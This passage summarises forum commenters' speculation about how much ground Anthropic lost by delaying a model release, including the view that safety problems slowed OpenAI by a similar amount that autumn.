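Outsiders can't easily tell how much Anthropic gave up by delaying. One commenter under StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the weeks of the delay on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably speak out if the delay were a cover for racing ahead. RogerDearnaley believes safety problems had slowed OpenAI by about as much that autumn. If so, Anthropic may have lost no ground to OpenAI.
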